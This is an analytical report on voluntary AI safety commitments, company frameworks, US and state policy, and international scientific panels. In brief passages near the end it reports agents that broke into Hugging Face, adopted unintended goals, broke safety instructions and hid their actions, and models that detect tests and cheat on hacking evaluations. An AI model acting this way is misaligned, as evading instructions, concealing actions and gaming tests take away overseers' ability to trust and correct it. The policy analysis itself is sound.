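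Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that adopted the best practices of all the others would have scored 54 percent.

The totals are less informative than the scores on particular criteria, several of which closely match what the companies promised at Seoul.

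| Promise at Seoul | What the frameworks contained |
|---|---|
| Define intolerable risks | Every company scored below 25 percent for setting a limit that outsiders could verify |
| Set out a process for risky models | Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide on release, but most used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing |
| Explain how outsiders take part | No company promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference |
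| Give reasons for changes | xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks without clear justification |

Stelling and colleagues discuss the limits of these scores. The scores measure what a company wrote, so a careless company with a long document may outscore a careful one with a short document. AI Lab Watch, which considers a company's wider conduct, gave Meta 5 percent. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third. But the Seoul commitments were promises to put things in writing, and reviewing documents is a fair test of whether companies did so.

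### How two companies loosened their terms

xAI's final framework, published in August 2025, was weaker than the draft that met the Seoul deadline. The draft committed the company to letting outside experts test its safeguards, while the final version said only that it "may" give them fuller copies of its publications. xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, and this too became something it "may" do. The draft contained specific limits on dangerous abilities, which the final version left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's limits on hacking skill. Signing the EU's Code three weeks earlier had not made xAI keep the stronger terms.

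Google DeepMind made its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research less precise. An earlier version mentioned doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024, while the later version referred only to "historical rates". The later version also allowed Google to consider how much risk a model would add beyond that from models competitors had already released.

Meta and Anthropic had similar clauses about competitors. The argument for these clauses is that a fixed limit puts a careful company at a disadvantage when others ignore it, without making anyone safer. The danger is that companies will loosen their limits one after another. If each new release can be 10 percent riskier than the most dangerous model already available, five successive releases could raise the risk by 61 percent without any company breaking its own rule.

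Stelling and colleagues found these changes by comparing old and new versions. Neither company explained enough for them to tell whether it had become less careful or had just written a shorter document.

### Google and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report

The best-known accusation that a company broke its Seoul promises concerns Google's delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers usually describe a model's abilities and safety tests in its model card. Google released an experimental version to the public on 25 March 2025 without a card, then published a six-page one 22 days later and a fuller one at the end of April.

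In August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public promises and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The institute reportedly received the model only after its public release.

The wording of the commitments is more favourable to Google than the parliamentarians were. Signatories promised to be transparent about how they met the commitments and to report their models' abilities and limitations, but the text sets no date for either. Under the text, companies should consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate". Google could therefore release the model first and report later without clearly breaking its word. But the parliamentarians had the better argument about the commitments' purpose, since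 a safety report is much less useful to the public if millions of people are already using the model.

The letter embarrassed Google for a few days, but less than a month later Google published the version of its framework with the looser terms, so the criticism did not make it more cautious about its written promises. Meanwhile, xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results.

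### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first public commitment of this kind. The company said it would not train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight later versions, from version 2.0 in October 2024 to version 3.4.

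Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, removed the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Stelling and colleagues contrast this revision with those of xAI and Google because Anthropic published its reasons at length. The May 2025 version had already moved in this direction by letting the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

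There is a good case that Anthropic's new policy conflicts with the Seoul commitments. The signatories said they could change how they met the commitments, as long as they explained why. They did not say they could drop them, and the promise to withhold a dangerous model has no exception for competition. Anthropic could answer that it has not released any model whose risks it considers intolerable, and nobody outside the company can show otherwise.

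Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge makes sense only if the company did not expect the other signatories to keep theirs. All of them had made the same promise, so a company that paused because a model became too dangerous to control should not have been the only one to pause. Neither Britain nor South Korea, which had collected the promises, appears to have objected in public.

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in August 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents. Those incidents and the attention they attracted explain the pauses better than the Seoul commitments do, since Anthropic had already withdrawn its pledge.

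### The White House commitments of 2023

Before the Seoul summit, seven companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and eight more companies signed in September. Apple joined the following year, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies agreed to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their model weights and report publicly on what their models can do. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not undo the commitments.

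*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question independently and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI got 83 percent, Anthropic 80 and Google 77, while Apple got 13. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92 percent, but half of them make no models that generate images or sound, and most of that half passed automatically.

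Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, and eleven of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure matches the scores they report for individual companies. Some of the eleven, such as Salesforce, mostly do not develop frontier models, and a company may have good security that it does not want to describe. Even so, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they were sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

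These scores do not show that the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the next eight, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already matched the commitments. That seems right, since the White House approached the leading developers first and these already had safety teams. The White House created no way to monitor the promises. It could have learned more by asking each company to report after six months on what it had changed, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

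### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump signed a new set of promises with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023 and at Seoul, were not among them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a single page with four layers of control:

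- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor

The accord has no legal force, and its text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

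The accord is more specific than the Seoul commitments about who should check a company's work, and it asks some signatories for something new. In SaferAI's review, OpenAI was the only one of the six with a clearly described board committee for AI risk. Anthropic scored 25 percent on that criterion, and Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI scored 10 percent or less. If those companies have working committees in 2027, the accord will probably be part of the reason.

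Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December. They would have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, and the published accounts of the agreement do not mention any duty to publish the findings.

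On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by four senior officials, including the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due on 1 February, the day after the last of the companies' deadlines.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Competitors that agree on how to develop a product risk breaking antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A law would protect the companies better than a voluntary accord, because they would be following a government requirement instead of an agreement among competitors.

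The White House had leverage that the hosts of the Seoul summit lacked. Four months before the accord, it had used an export control letter to take Anthropic's newest models off the market. Companies that sign a promise to such a government have reason to think they could be penalized for breaking it, although the accord does not mention penalties.

### The case for pledges

Supporters of voluntary commitments can defend them even if some companies break them. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that such promises gradually become shared tests, similar standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. In this view, the Seoul commitments gave companies and governments a common vocabulary of frameworks, thresholds and safeguards, and let outsiders see when a company backed away from its promises. Legislators then wrote the same ideas into law. In the British announcement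 of the commitments, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they would help to lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them.

Anthropic and OpenAI were already using the main terms of the Seoul commitments in their policies, but the commitments spread them to companies that had not used them. Companies still measure risk differently, so one company's "severe" risk cannot be compared with another's. Governments never produced the common thresholds they had planned.

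The commitments also made it easier to see when companies retreated. SaferAI could not have shown that xAI dropped its limits if xAI had not written them down to meet the Seoul deadline. But exposure has rarely had visible consequences. Google loosened its framework soon after the parliamentarians' letter, xAI kept its weaker version, and Anthropic explained its change openly but did not restore the pledge. Customers do not seem to choose models based on developers' safety frameworks, so a company loses little when a campaign group gives it a low grade.

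### From pledges to state law

The best evidence that pledges became law comes from California. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, which would have settled the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. If they significantly change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. These duties closely resemble what the companies promised at Seoul.

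The idea predates the Seoul summit, however. In February 2024, three months before the summit, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety protocols. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. In Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, the legislature found that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

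That finding is direct evidence that voluntary practice influenced the law. Companies that already published frameworks also had less reason to oppose a duty to publish them, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The Seoul commitments contributed by increasing the number of companies with frameworks. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had theirs anyway, and California would probably have passed a similar law without the summit.

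SB 53 also leaves out the strictest promise the Seoul signatories made, which was not to release models that pose too great a risk. SB 1047 would have imposed a similar rule by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it handles catastrophic risks, and lets it decide which risks are too great.

A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI spent more than $1 million every two days searching its records for incidents after the Medicare breach. A company can also reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than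 the company's voluntary policy.

Anthropic revised its safety framework three times between March and July 2026, according to the list of changes reproduced in *Silent Revision* (2026), a paper on undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks. It changed its threshold for AI that automates research in June and again in July, and its threshold for chemical and biological weapons in June. The list gives brief reasons, such as better reflecting "the underlying threat model". But *Silent Revision* found that the three earlier versions were no longer on the site that hosts the document, so readers could see that a threshold had changed but could not compare the old one with the new.

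Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond California law by requiring safety audits. This requirement has little basis in the Seoul text, in which companies promised only to explain how outsiders were involved. Crowell & Moring attributes the recent wave of state laws to more powerful models and growing concern about their risks, especially after AI agents broke into computer systems. That explains the audit requirement better than it explains California's SB 53, which became law the year before those incidents. A few companies had promised outside audits before any state required them. G42 committed to annual audits and Anthropic to reviews of whether it followed its procedures, but neither promise came from the Seoul text.

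The promises in the federal accord of September 2026 repeat several principles already in state law and in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. If Congress passes the bill, it will be hard to tell whether the accord helped. It might have made the duties familiar to companies, or given politicians who dislike regulation a reason to wait.

Britain's experience supports the second possibility. On the first day of the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Two and a half years later, Britain still has no law requiring developers to keep the promises they made there. South Korea, its co-host, passed its AI Basic Act seven months after the summit, though its legislators had already been working on AI bills for years.

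## Scientific panels: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for a shared account of the science so that they could debate AI from the same facts. Britain has run the resulting International AI Safety Report since then. The United Nations (UN) has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Ten government testing offices belong to a network that tries to agree on how to measure what models can do. No company or government has to act on what any of these bodies publishes.

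### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what general-purpose models can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work, it leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had included.

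The British government commissioned the report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and the Crown owns the copyright. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff for the 2026 edition came from AISI, and the other five came from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Britain therefore probably pays most of the running costs, but the writers have full control over the text.

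More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel. Outside specialists read early drafts. The nominees then comment on the full draft, along with senior academics, companies and campaign groups. Nominees may give only technical feedback, and the writers decide which changes to make, so no government can remove text.

The Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for countries as different as China, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia to nominate experts. A government can accept that AI helps criminals hack without accepting that it should regulate developers. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that every government faces. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, but people may be harmed while it waits for proof.

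The United States backed the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and commented on drafts of the next one, but declined to endorse the final version. Its reasons are unclear. The scientific loss was small, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft. The decision matters more politically, because the government with the most authority over those companies no longer endorses the main international account of their products' risks.

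### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote in August, set up the UN panel and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is to write one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can also publish short briefs. Military AI is outside its remit, so it could not have examined the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

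Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for developing countries, notes that four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. It also describes a dispute over the panel's independence, in which developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel is run, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

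The resolution gives the panel little money of its own. The UN has to provide a secretariat from existing resources, and the Assembly encourages donations from governments, foundations and companies, as long as donors make them public. Company donations would be in tension with the wish to keep the panel independent of the industry.

The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian nominee's links with a state-owned bank. Two of the members are nevertheless from the United States, according to the development research institute IISD.

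The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting, and plans a full one for 2027. Its main warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bengio and his co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations because these would have politicised the evidence.

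The panel's first brief came out in September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's argument that humans could lose control of an AI system if it has a goal they did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows this. The panel found all three in the incident. It concluded that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

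Woodward and Rogoyski had blamed the people who set up the test and argued that the models were following instructions. The panel's brief does not settle this disagreement. Under the resolution, the panel's job is to analyse existing research. It has no power to demand a company's records, so it has to rely on what OpenAI and outside investigators disclose.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first, and most others put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

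The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year, and its formal product is a summary by its two chairs. In 2027 the chairs will also try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. In a review during the session that opens that September, the General Assembly can decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to adopt it.

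### The network of testing offices

The testing offices of Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The change may have made it easier for the United States to stay in the network, which is the only one of the three bodies that the US government still supports.

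Members have run joint tests, including one in July 2025 on how to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. Testers can get very different results from the same model if they use different rules. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts to break into a computer. An office that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 30 percent. Another allows five attempts and counts a single success as a pass. If the attempts are independent, it will report:

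1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 = 83 percent

The network completed its first guidance for outside testers in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its advice on choosing a test, keeping settings and scoring consistent, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping records. These rules are sensible, but AISI names no national test that changed because of them. The known influence is that of a national agency on the network, since the guidance builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency. Members may have adjusted their tests without announcing it, which they could show by publishing their settings before and after a joint exercise.

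### Effects on laws, summits and developers

California provides the best evidence that the Safety Report has influenced a law. SB 53 sets out four categories of safety incident for reporting, and Tanner and colleagues say these provisions draw on the Safety Report and on a report on frontier AI that California's governor had commissioned. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, two of the main writers of the California report, later helped write the 2026 Safety Report. Legislators could therefore have heard much the same advice from these experts without the Safety Report.

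The Safety Report may also have influenced Chinese AI law. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and participants in a discussion that Brookings published said these categories appear in Chinese law. They spoke anonymously and the published summary does not name the law, so the claim is hard to check.

A government also commits itself to little by adopting a report's categories, since most of the definitions of general-purpose AI that Schwab and colleagues found are in non-binding documents. A shared vocabulary can make later laws more compatible, but it does not require governments to pass them.

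The Safety Report has had less visible effect on the summits it was meant to inform. Its three versions came out shortly before the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits, but governments never agreed on the risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had planned to set.

Legislators and ministers also tend to use evidence from their own inquiries and national bodies. The Australian committee that examined the Medicare breach questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer in person. When Burnham warned in November that AI could outpace human control, he cited a letter from AISI. The international reports may have influenced both indirectly, but neither Burnham nor the committee needed them to learn about the problem.

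No developer appears to have publicly credited either panel with a change to a model or a release. OpenAI paused some of its work in the same week as the UN brief, but it did so because of an incident in its own training.

Bengio may have had more influence than either document, because he helped write the EU's Code of Practice. Tanner and colleagues report that participants saw views on AI risk converging, partly because the Safety Report and the UN report raise similar issues. But Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

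### The climate comparison

Supporters of the UN panel often compare it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate science for governments since 1988. When the General Assembly endorsed the IPCC that year, it also asked for ideas for a possible climate treaty. Governments opened negotiations in 1990 and signed the treaty in 1992. They have met almost every year since 1995 to negotiate under it. In 2015 they asked the IPCC for a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, which it delivered in 2018.

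| Body | Governments' part in the text | Time between main reports | Talks that use the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Nominees comment, and the writers decide | About a year | AI summits, which produce voluntary statements |
| UN panel on AI | None, though governments appoint the members | A year | The Global Dialogue, which produces a summary |
| IPCC | They review drafts and approve the summary | Six to seven years | Climate conferences, which negotiate under a treaty |

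Government approval makes the IPCC slow, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. But ministers cannot easily dispute a finding in negotiations when their own officials have approved it. The AI panels gave up this advantage for speed and independence. Under IPCC rules, the United States would have had to argue with other governments over particular sentences of the Safety Report instead of just leaving its name off.

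Even the IPCC has had limited success, because global emissions kept rising after 1992. Climate negotiators at least had a treaty that let them turn findings into targets. AI officials have no equivalent, and the nearest thing is the consultation planned for 2027. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. According to a Chatham House study that Schwab and colleagues cite, real coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if governments can build on existing institutions. If that is right, the panels could be useful later even if they change little now.

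### Annual reports on a monthly field

A common objection to the panels is that AI moves too quickly for them. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The UN panel says that the length of software tasks agents can do doubles every four to seven months. If m is the number of months between reports and d is the doubling time, then:

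Growth between reports = 2^(m/d)

In the year between reports, the length of tasks that AI agents can do grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of eight if it doubles every four. Over the IPCC's cycle of at least six years, it would double at least ten times.

The panels have tried to move faster. Two updates to the Safety Report came out between its 2025 and 2026 editions, including one on safeguards that the Australian Government reproduces as *Second key update* (2025). The UN panel's brief on Hugging Face took two months. Outside reviewers have less time to find mistakes in faster work, and the Council on Foreign Relations warns that the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

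Some findings also stay useful longer than benchmark scores do. In February the Safety Report warned that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in them. Five months later AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The models had changed by then, but a government that had read the warning still had good reason to doubt a reassuring test result.

Governments have no duty to act on a panel's advice, which is a harder problem that faster reports would not solve. They ignored parts of the IPCC's advice for decades, and an AI panel has neither a treaty behind it nor a deadline that forces ministers to respond.

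### What the panels offer a country without chips or testers

A country with no AI computing power or testing institute can get a free review of the evidence from scientists who do not work for a supplier. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has an executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text is only in English and French. A small ministry that could never employ specialists in biology, cyberattacks and labour markets can use the report to question a company's sales pitch, though it would still need someone with the time and training to read it.

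The panels also give states a seat. Rwanda and Nigeria nominate experts to the Safety Report's advisory panel, and the UN panel has members from Senegal, Uganda and Saint Kitts and Nevis. A seat does not make Senegal the equal of the United States in AI, so Guterres overstated the UN panel's effect when he said, as Newsday reported, that it would let every state "engage on an equal footing". Other forums have a narrower membership. No African state was among the eleven non-member countries that helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and Kenya is the only African member of the testing network.

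The network's published advice is also useful to governments outside it. France's institute recommends that testers with little money first identify the decision a test will inform and the result that would change it, then start with light tests. A health ministry choosing a chatbot could ask it a few hundred common questions in local languages and have nurses mark the answers. The ministry would not need its own chips or access to the model's weights, and it could refuse to buy a chatbot that fails.

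More practical help from the UN is still mostly a plan. Guterres says a UN-supported network now has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, and he has proposed a global fund for building AI capacity, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The fund does not yet exist. China is competing for the same countries. In July, 29 states signed an agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought that it offered few clear commitments and that China had done more to build capacity abroad by releasing open models, which a government can run today on a few rented chips.
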